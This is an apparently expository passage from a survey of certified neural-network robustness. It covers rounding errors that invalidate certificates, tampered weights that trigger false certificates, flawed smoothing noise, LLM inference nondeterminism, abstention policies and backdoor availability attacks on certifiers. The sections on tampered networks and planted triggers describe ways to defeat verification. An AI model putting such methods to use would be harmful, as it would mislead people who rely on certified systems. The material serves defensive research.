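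Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can issue false certificates, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. With α = 0.001, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. However, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only reduces the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and tripling the number of samples restores the original radius. The amount of computation sampling requires is therefore a stronger argument against smoothing than the chance of error.

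## Do the proofs hold for the network as it runs in floating point?

Nearly all the certificates for real-valued networks described so far assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the network it runs is a slightly different function, and a proof about the exact network doesn't necessarily apply to it. In tests on ordinary image classifiers, the rounding differences invalidated certificates only at radii far smaller than those used in practice. But someone who chooses the weights can make the differences large enough to invalidate certificates at standard radii.

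### How the order of a sum changes its result

Single precision, the usual format for image classifiers, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, the numbers it can store are 2 apart. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

If the two large terms cancel first, the result is 1, which is correct. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 in either order. If a classifier returned class A whenever this sum exceeded 1/2, its answer for the same input and weights would depend on the number format and the order of the additions.

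Each layer of a network computes many sums of products, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. Murray uses a standard bound on their rounding error. If a single operation has a relative error of at most u, a sum of n products has an error of at most about n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For the three terms above, the bound is about 6, while the actual error is 0 or 1. The bound holds for every order of addition. It depends on the size of the terms rather than that of the result, so large terms that nearly cancel can leave a small result with a large error.

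Several things can change the order in which a computer adds numbers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists the number of requests a server processes together (the batch size), how the software splits long sums, and the size of the blocks it processes. Processors also differ in how many numbers they can add at once.

Running many additions in parallel does not by itself make the result vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and getting identical results. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that results from online services vary mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server. A user who sends the same request twice may therefore get two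 different answers because of other users' requests. A forum summary of the work reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, but that all 1,000 were the same with software that adds in the same order for every batch size.

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that the differences between batches were small but correlated, so we can't assume that these errors average out as independent ones would.

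### How often does the answer change?

For image classifiers, the class rarely changes even when all the scores do. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small CIFAR-10 network in single precision on four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs. All four computers gave identical outputs for 1,000 images when they used the same kind of software routine. Switching one computer to another set of routines changed the output for every image but didn't change any of the 1,000 predicted classes. On average, only about the first 15 of the 23 stored fraction bits still agreed after the switch.

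After they quantised the network to 8-bit integers, its outputs were identical in every configuration. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as no intermediate result is too large for its format. Some x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers, have an instruction that clips intermediate sums to 16 bits, so the total can depend on the order of addition.

The paper also describes earlier work by Schlögl and co-workers, who found up to 26 different sets of outputs when they ran the same network with the same program on 75 x86 machines. They also constructed images close to the decision boundary that the network classified differently depending on the processor.

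Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how batch size affects the classification of noisy images in *ProCerDCL*. They classified each image twice, first in a batch of 256 and then on its own. With NVIDIA's TensorRT software, the class changed for 4 of 25,088 images in a network that reads handwritten digits, and for 1 of 25,600 in a network that reads house numbers. No classes changed with another program, TorchInductor. Running the same batch ten times or replacing half of its images also changed no classes.

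Language models are much more sensitive. At each step, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Under *greedy decoding* it always picks the highest-scoring token, so it adds no randomness. But each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one changed token can alter all the text that follows. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that many evaluations and software tests assume greedy decoding always gives the same output, and that the output can vary enough to invalidate a benchmark comparison.

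*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested 150 prompts in BF16, a format common in language models that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Processing the prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69.3% of the outputs within 128 tokens. If every token were equally likely to change, a rate of about 0.9% per token would be enough to produce this result. The effect doesn't grow steadily with batch size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's output changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

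Higher precision makes outputs much more consistent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several configurations. More than 90% of the outputs varied in BF16, compared with 2.2% in single precision.

Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to another 16-bit format on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of outputs changed, depending on the model and the test. Recalculating the last layer in single precision whenever the margin was small raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. This recalculation stopped helping with batches of eight or more, because errors from earlier layers dominated.

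Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of the variation on a given machine. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often mix GPU types and programs, so some variation will remain.

### Two ways rounding can undermine a proof

A verifier's own rounding errors can make its conclusion false even for the ideal network. Suppose an input has margin 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 3, so the input is robust at every radius below 1/3. The single-precision number nearest to 1/3 is about 0.33333334, which is slightly too large. A certifier that reports this radius includes inputs that the network might assign to another class. Jin and co-workers (2024), cited by Murray, found adversarial examples inside radii that rounding had inflated.

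A verifier can prevent this by rounding each bound in the safe direction. In the example, the radius becomes 0.33333331. Tobler and co-workers built a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

However, even if the verifier calculates exactly, the network still rounds, so a certificate that holds for the ideal network can be false for the one the computer runs. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

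In 2021, researchers exploited numerical errors in both verifiers and deployed networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that Zombori and co-workers built networks that made a complete verifier give wrong results through numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. A complete verifier can certify such an input for the network in exact arithmetic, even though rounding makes the deployed network change its answer within ε of the input.

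### Sound in theory and sound in practice

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed network could produce. They proved that a theoretically sound verifier can fail to be practically sound, even for a simple sum.

The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ shows how this happens. The exact answer is 1, but a computer that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0. Suppose a verifier keeps an interval for each intermediate result and rounds its ends outwards. If it cancels the large terms first, nothing needs rounding, and the final interval contains only 1. If it adds from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2, which includes both results.

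Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of addition and the same precision. If the order is unknown, a verifier could try to find and use the one that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues showed that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order, and they suspect that the search is NP-hard.

A verifier may not need to find it, though, because the error bound from the start of this section covers every order. That bound puts the computed sum between about −5 and 7, an interval that is wide but safe and easy to calculate. Practical soundness may therefore require less computation than Szász and colleagues suggest, as long as the precision is known and the looser bounds still prove something useful.

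To test existing verifiers, researchers tampered with a network for handwritten digits so that it worked normally under some numerical conditions, with 98.11% accuracy, and failed under others, with 0.11% accuracy. One version failed when a GPU processed images one at a time but worked normally when the same GPU processed them in batches of ten.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. Each tampered network misclassifies nearly everything under some possible conditions, so a practically sound verifier should certify almost nothing. They counted a verifier as successful if its certified accuracy was 0%.

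| What triggers the failure | Verifier configurations that detected it | Did it occur in the environments tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 | no |

In the precision test, the network failed only in a format different from the one the verifier used, and every configuration missed the failure. The result for the hardest order is less worrying in practice, since none of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size made the network fail. It is still a failure of soundness, because some possible order would make the network fail.

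These networks are the work of an attacker, so the test doesn't indicate how often an honestly trained network gets a false certificate.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

Murray investigated whether the proofs hold in floating point, using the certifier by Tobler and co-workers. The certifier uses the Lipschitz check (margin above Lε), which usually overestimates how far the margin can fall, so one might expect the overestimate to cover any rounding errors. The certifier calculates exactly, so only rounding in the network could have caused a false certificate.

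Despite this caution, Murray found false certificates for all three networks, which classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 images. The search started from test images, moved them close to the decision boundary, and looked for certified inputs with a neighbour that the network classified differently. The size of the false certificates depended on the number format.

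| Format | Significant binary digits | ℓ2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Storing a 28 × 28 image with 8-bit pixels can cause an ℓ2 error of 0.055, six times the largest radius in the table.

A second search was restricted to conditions an ordinary user would face. The certified image had to come from the test set, its neighbour had to have 8-bit pixels too, and the radius was the standard one for each dataset, between 0.141 and 0.3. This search found no false certificates for the single-precision networks.

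A failed attack does not prove that the certificates are correct, but there is good reason to expect the attack to fail. Rounding errors can make a certificate false only if they exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which Lε overestimates the fall in the margin. Most test images pass comfortably, and these networks' rounding errors are very small.

The result changed when Murray chose weights that enlarge the rounding errors. For handwritten digits, the errors became about a million times larger, yet accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The same attack showed that at least 24 of these certificates (0.25%) were false. At least 204 certificates (2.5%) were false for Fashion MNIST, and at least 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10.

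Raising the Lipschitz constant would not fix this, because no finite constant describes the network as it runs.

### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and allows for rounding separately. Let m̂ be the margin that the computer calculates at x for a given rival class. The input gets a certificate if, for every rival,

m̂ > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

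Here E₀ bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E₁ bounds how far it can move the margin anywhere in the perturbation ball.

The exact margin at x could be as low as m̂ − E₀. At another input in the ball, the exact margin can be lower by up to Lε, and rounding can lower the computed margin by up to another E₁. If E₀ + Lε + E₁ < m̂, the computed margin stays positive and the class doesn't change. For example, with m̂ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the ordinary check leaves m̂ − Lε = 0.4, so the input keeps its certificate if E₀ + E₁ < 0.4.

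The method calculates these bounds one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer are wrong by at most D, the values leaving it are wrong by at most

αD + β.

The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers the new rounding errors, which grow with the number and size of the values the layer adds up. D starts at zero because the input is already in the computer's format. The method also has to check that no value in the ball exceeds the largest number the format can store.

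These worst-case bounds can be much larger than the real errors. Before deployment, one can run the network in double precision, measure how much its values differ from those in single precision, and use the differences to tighten the bounds. The table shows the certified accuracy of single-precision networks with and without these measurements.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Worst-case bounds | With measurements |
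|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy under the worst-case bounds because its input is long relative to the radius. The bound on rounding grows with the length of the whole input, while Lε grows only with the radius. The CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class network, which loses less than one percentage point. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers.

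The check first requires a calculation for each network, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. It then takes about 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. It rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found. On the networks with adversarial weights, it certified no inputs at the standard radii.

Murray compared it with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even with a lenient allowance for single-precision errors and a smaller set of changes to cover. Neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding in double precision, but neither could certify anything in half precision.

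The main limitation of Murray's certifier is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding rules. It does not cover chips with their own arithmetic or software that merges several operations into one. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

### Smoothing with rounded noise

The proof behind randomised smoothing holds despite rounding in the base classifier, but it assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer cannot produce because it draws noise from a finite set of numbers.

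Suppose a noise generator returns only multiples of 2⁻¹⁰. Adding this noise to an input of 0 always gives a multiple of 2⁻¹⁰, but adding it to 2⁻¹¹ never does. A base classifier that checks for such multiples could return class A for every noisy copy of 0 and class B for every noisy copy of 2⁻¹¹. With 100,000 samples, smoothing would certify 0 at its maximum radius of 3.81σ, even though 2⁻¹¹, which is less than 0.0005 away, has a different class.

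Voráček and Hein showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that ordinary floating-point noise has the same weakness. In their simplest example, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected method is about as fast as the usual one and gave matching certificates for the standard classifiers they tested.

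### Can a floating-point network be provably robust?

A network that runs in floating point can still be provably robust. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered any classifier, not necessarily a network, that takes floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 and is robust at ℓ∞ radius ε on some set of them. They proved that some floating-point network gives the same class for each input in that set, and that interval bounds can certify the network's robustness there at the same radius. The result covers ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, provided that the computer rounds them correctly.

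The result even covers networks with no activation function. In exact arithmetic, the scores of such a network are linear in its input, but rounding adds jumps. For example, in single precision, adding 2²⁴ to a number and then subtracting 2²⁴ turns 0.9 into 0 and 1.1 into 2. This operation is a step function, like the activation functions of a quantised network.

An exact match is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, just as a lookup table can store any classifier on a bounded grid. The theorem doesn't provide a training method or guarantee that the network will be a practical size. It also assumes that additions run from left to right, so the guarantee might fail on hardware that uses another order. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the low accuracy of today's provably robust networks isn't caused by a basic limit on what floating-point networks can represent.

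### Testing a compiled network by sampling

Before deployment, a program called a *compiler* often merges and reorders a network's operations to make it faster. Even when the exact order is unknown, one can compare the compiled network with the original on random inputs. Li and colleagues draw these inputs uniformly from a perturbation ball. Their method accepts the compiled network if the two networks probably disagree on no more than a chosen share of the ball, rejects it if they clearly disagree on more, and otherwise reports that the evidence is inconclusive.

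As with the earlier tests in random noise, a small sample without disagreements proves little. A simple test needs about 4,600 inputs with no disagreement to show with 99% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Li and colleagues check the results as they arrive, using bounds that allow for repeated checks, so they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the method accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. This is good evidence that compilation rarely changes the class of a random nearby input. Like SimCert's guarantee, this result offers little protection against an attacker. Also, two networks that agree everywhere in the ball are still not robust if both change class at the same places within it.

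### How much does it matter?

When an ordinary image classifier runs in single precision, rounding inside the network matters far less to a single decision than rounding of the input. In the earlier example of random 28 × 28 images, 8-bit rounding of the input could change the class of about 15% of the images, but only about 0.008% are within 10⁻⁶ of the boundary.

Language models' outputs often change even without an attacker, because the models use low precision and make hundreds of decisions in a row. A changed token doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, but it makes results harder to reproduce and audit.

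An attacker who controls only the input can sometimes find an image that the network classifies differently on different processors. Murray's search suggests that this gives the attacker little power over certified test images at standard radii, at least for honestly trained networks in single precision.

An attacker who supplies the weights is much more dangerous. The tampered networks had nearly normal accuracy in ordinary tests, and a certifier with a formal proof of correctness still issued false certificates for them. Someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source should therefore not rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic. A check that accounts for rounding errors is safer, and so is an integer network whose arithmetic the verifier can reproduce exactly.

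## What can a system do with an input too close to the boundary to call?

A system can return "don't know" for inputs near the decision boundary, but it can't do so for an exactly defined set of them. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" above 0.01, "negative" below −0.01 and "don't know" in between. This replaces the boundary at zero with two boundaries, at 0.01 and −0.01, and no program can classify an input that lies exactly on either. This is why the extra class for unfamiliar inputs in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* was not computable. Letting the permitted answers overlap avoids this problem.

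### Overlapping answers

*Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to make decisions about real numbers computable. A program may give no answer for some inputs, as the sign test does at zero, or it may give different answers to the same input on different occasions.

The second option is to choose a tolerance δ and permit "positive" for every input above −δ and "negative" for every input below δ, so both answers are acceptable within δ of zero. If δ = 0.01, the program needs only the approximation q₇, which is within 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) of the input x. It returns "positive" if q₇ is at least zero and "negative" otherwise. When it returns "positive", x is at least −0.0078, and when it returns "negative", x is below 0.0078, so the answer is always permitted.

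However, the answer can depend on the approximation as well as the input. For x = 0.005, q₇ could be 0.012 or −0.002, and the program would return "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second. Two parts of a system that classify the same quantity separately may therefore disagree, so it is safer to classify it once and pass on the answer.

Overlap also makes "don't know" workable. For example, a program might be allowed to return "positive" only above zero, "negative" only below zero, and "don't know" anywhere within 0.01 of zero. It reads q₈, whose error is at most 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0039), and returns "positive" if q₈ is above 2⁻⁸, "negative" if q₈ is below −2⁻⁸, and "don't know" otherwise. It always stops, never gets the sign wrong, and returns "don't know" only for inputs within 0.0078 of zero. A sensor with a fixed error of 0.0039 is accurate enough for this. The "don't know" zone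 has no sharp edge, because an input of 0.005 may get either "positive" or "don't know", depending on the reading.

### Returning several classes

A classifier can return every class that is still possible instead of refusing to answer. Zhou and colleagues study approximations that take a set of possible inputs and return at least every class the original classifier gives to those inputs. They call such an approximation robust if enlarging the set of inputs by a small enough amount never adds a class to the output.

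Their example classifier returns class 1 for inputs from −1 to 0 and class 2 for inputs above 0 and up to 1. Returning only class 1 at zero isn't robust in this sense, because class 2 begins immediately to the right. They prove that every classifier has a tightest robust approximation, one that returns no unnecessary classes. In the example, it returns both classes at zero and one class everywhere else. They also prove that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier on a connected domain returns several classes for at least one exactly known input. If it always returned one class, it would be continuous and therefore constant.

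If a sensor's error is at most 0.01, a reading of 0.05 means that the input lies between 0.04 and 0.06, and the tightest approximation returns only class 2. For a reading of 0.005, it returns both classes. When there are more than two classes, returning the possible classes is more informative than refusing to answer, since it may rule out all but two of a hundred.

Zhou and colleagues note that no one yet knows whether the tightest approximation is computable in general. In practice, systems have to use looser approximations, which may return several classes even for inputs well away from the boundary.

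### Refusing when confidence is low

The oldest policy in common use is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. Under this rule, the system refuses to answer when refusing carries a smaller expected penalty than answering. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake, c for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system refuses when p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2, where the system answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8.

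The threshold of 0.8 between answering and refusing is another boundary, but mistakes near it add little to the expected loss. At p = 0.8, both choices have an expected loss of 0.2. If the estimate of p is off by 0.01, choosing wrongly adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss.

A more serious problem is that the true probabilities are usually unknown. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and co-workers showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. A network's confidence can be a very bad estimate. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't move the decision boundary, but it can raise the confidence from 62% to 99.3%, turning a refusal into an answer.

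Choosing the threshold from labelled examples avoids relying on these numbers as probabilities. *ShiftGuard* (2026) defines two measures of the result: *coverage*, the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong, and with a threshold it refuses 2,000 images, including 800 of the wrong ones. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk falls from 10% to 200/8,000, or 2.5%.

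Plotting selective risk against coverage shows the whole trade-off between them. The area under this curve can be small just because the classifier makes few mistakes, so *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) subtracts the area for an ideal score, with which the classifier would refuse every wrong answer before any right one.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares three ways to choose a threshold that meets a target accuracy on the inputs the system answers. It tests them on ImageNet, using 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold. The most cautious method guarantees the target with high probability and answers the fewest images. All such guarantees concern averages over inputs like the labelled ones, so they don't cover an adversary, who can search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

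### Refusing without a certificate or a clear vote

A stricter policy is to answer only when a verifier certifies the input at a chosen ε, although a certified answer can still be wrong.

Papers on certification usually report certified accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate coverage or selective risk. The most accurate LipNeXt network in the earlier table classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and has 81.7% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255. Under this policy, it would refuse the 11.0% of images that it classifies correctly but can't certify. It might also refuse any share of the 7.3% it gets wrong. Total refusals are therefore between 11.0% and 18.3%, and the error rate on the remaining images is between 0% and 8.2%.

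With randomised smoothing, the system refuses to classify an input when too few of its noisy samples agree on a class. The required majority shrinks as the number of samples grows. At α = 0.001, at least 123 of 200 samples (61.5%) must agree before the lower bound on the leading class's probability exceeds 1/2. With 100,000 samples, about 50.5% is enough.

The choice of noise can matter even more. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) used language models to detect attacks in network traffic records, with 200 samples per record. On one dataset, the system refused to classify up to 68% of records when the noise affected every feature, but 8% when it affected only features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. Much of this difference arose because the models had been trained on the second kind of noise. The certificates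 obtained with that noise also cover only changes to those features.

| Reason for refusing | What an answer guarantees |
|---|---|
| Confidence below a threshold set on labelled examples | Error among all answers is within the target on average or with high probability, for similar inputs |
| No certificate at ε | Every input within ε gets the same class |
| No clear majority under noise | The class is the true winner of the vote, with probability at least 1 − α |

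*Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that a report on certified radii overstates the guarantee if it leaves out refusals. The paper's attack tests required the classifier to return a class every time, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier refused to answer.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

If computing time doesn't matter, noticing that someone has altered an input is not much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection can handle alterations of at most twice the radius that classification can.

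A *detector* here is a classifier that may also refuse to classify an input. It succeeds on a test input x at radius ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same class or refuses. Refusing the unaltered x counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. By the theorem, any detector that fails on a share β of inputs at radius ε can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and fails on at most a share β at radius ε/2.

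Suppose the new classifier receives an input x′ within ε/2 of x. It runs the detector on x′ and returns the class if the detector gives one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x′ for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's class. The search always succeeds because the ball contains x, which the detector accepts. Any input it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its class is right.

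Tramèr also proved a converse. A classifier that is correct throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x can be turned into a detector that refuses any input with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. If the detector accepts an input x′ within ε of x, the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly and gives x′ the same label, so x′ is also labelled correctly.

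Tramèr states the converse for every distance metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which may not exist on a grid. If ε is one step of an 8-bit image, a ball of radius half a step contains only its centre, so the proof's detector never rejects an input, even when a neighbouring image is misclassified. The proof does work on the grid under ℓ∞ when ε is an even number of steps, such as 8/255.

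A system can use a certificate instead of a search to decide which inputs to refuse, which makes refusal useful in practice. If the LipNeXt network refuses every input it can't certify at 36/255, then for 81.7% of test images, any change of up to 72/255 will result in either the right class or a refusal. Without refusals, the network's certified accuracy at 72/255 is 68.6%.

The first theorem is much less practical, because searching a ball for an accepted input is intractable for a deep network. A task could therefore still have an efficient robust detector but no efficient robust classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data rather than computation seems to limit robust classifiers today. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies how the outcome depends on the computing power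 of the attacker and the defender.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at radius 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues was also among the 12. Most of these detectors had not been tested against attacks adapted to them, and later attacks broke many of them.

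Certified results closely match the factor of two. A certified detector had 37% accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at half that radius, 4/255. Tramèr considers this comparison less meaningful because unlimited computing time could plausibly improve certificates.

### Who handles the refused inputs?

An attacker can force a refusal with a smaller change than a wrong answer requires. Suppose an input is 1 unit from a flat boundary, and the system refuses any input it can't certify within a radius of 0.3. The attacker must move the input 1 unit to change its class, but only 0.7 to make the system refuse. Under Tramèr's definition, that refusal is a success for the detector, although it may have been the attacker's goal.

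Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that someone who can influence training can make a system refuse many more inputs. They planted hidden triggers in a network that still appeared normal in tests. When an input contained a trigger, the certifier remained sound but usually couldn't find a proof, so the system refused most of these inputs. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

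Each refused input goes to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program. If a clinic's system refuses 5% of 10,000 images, specialists must examine 500. If it refuses 60%, they must examine 6,000 and may have to hurry or leave some patients waiting. Lorenz and colleagues describe this as a choice between worse decisions and a less available system. The right choice depends on the application. A mail server can hold a suspicious message until someone checks it, but a car that can't classify an obstacle still has to brake, steer or carry on.
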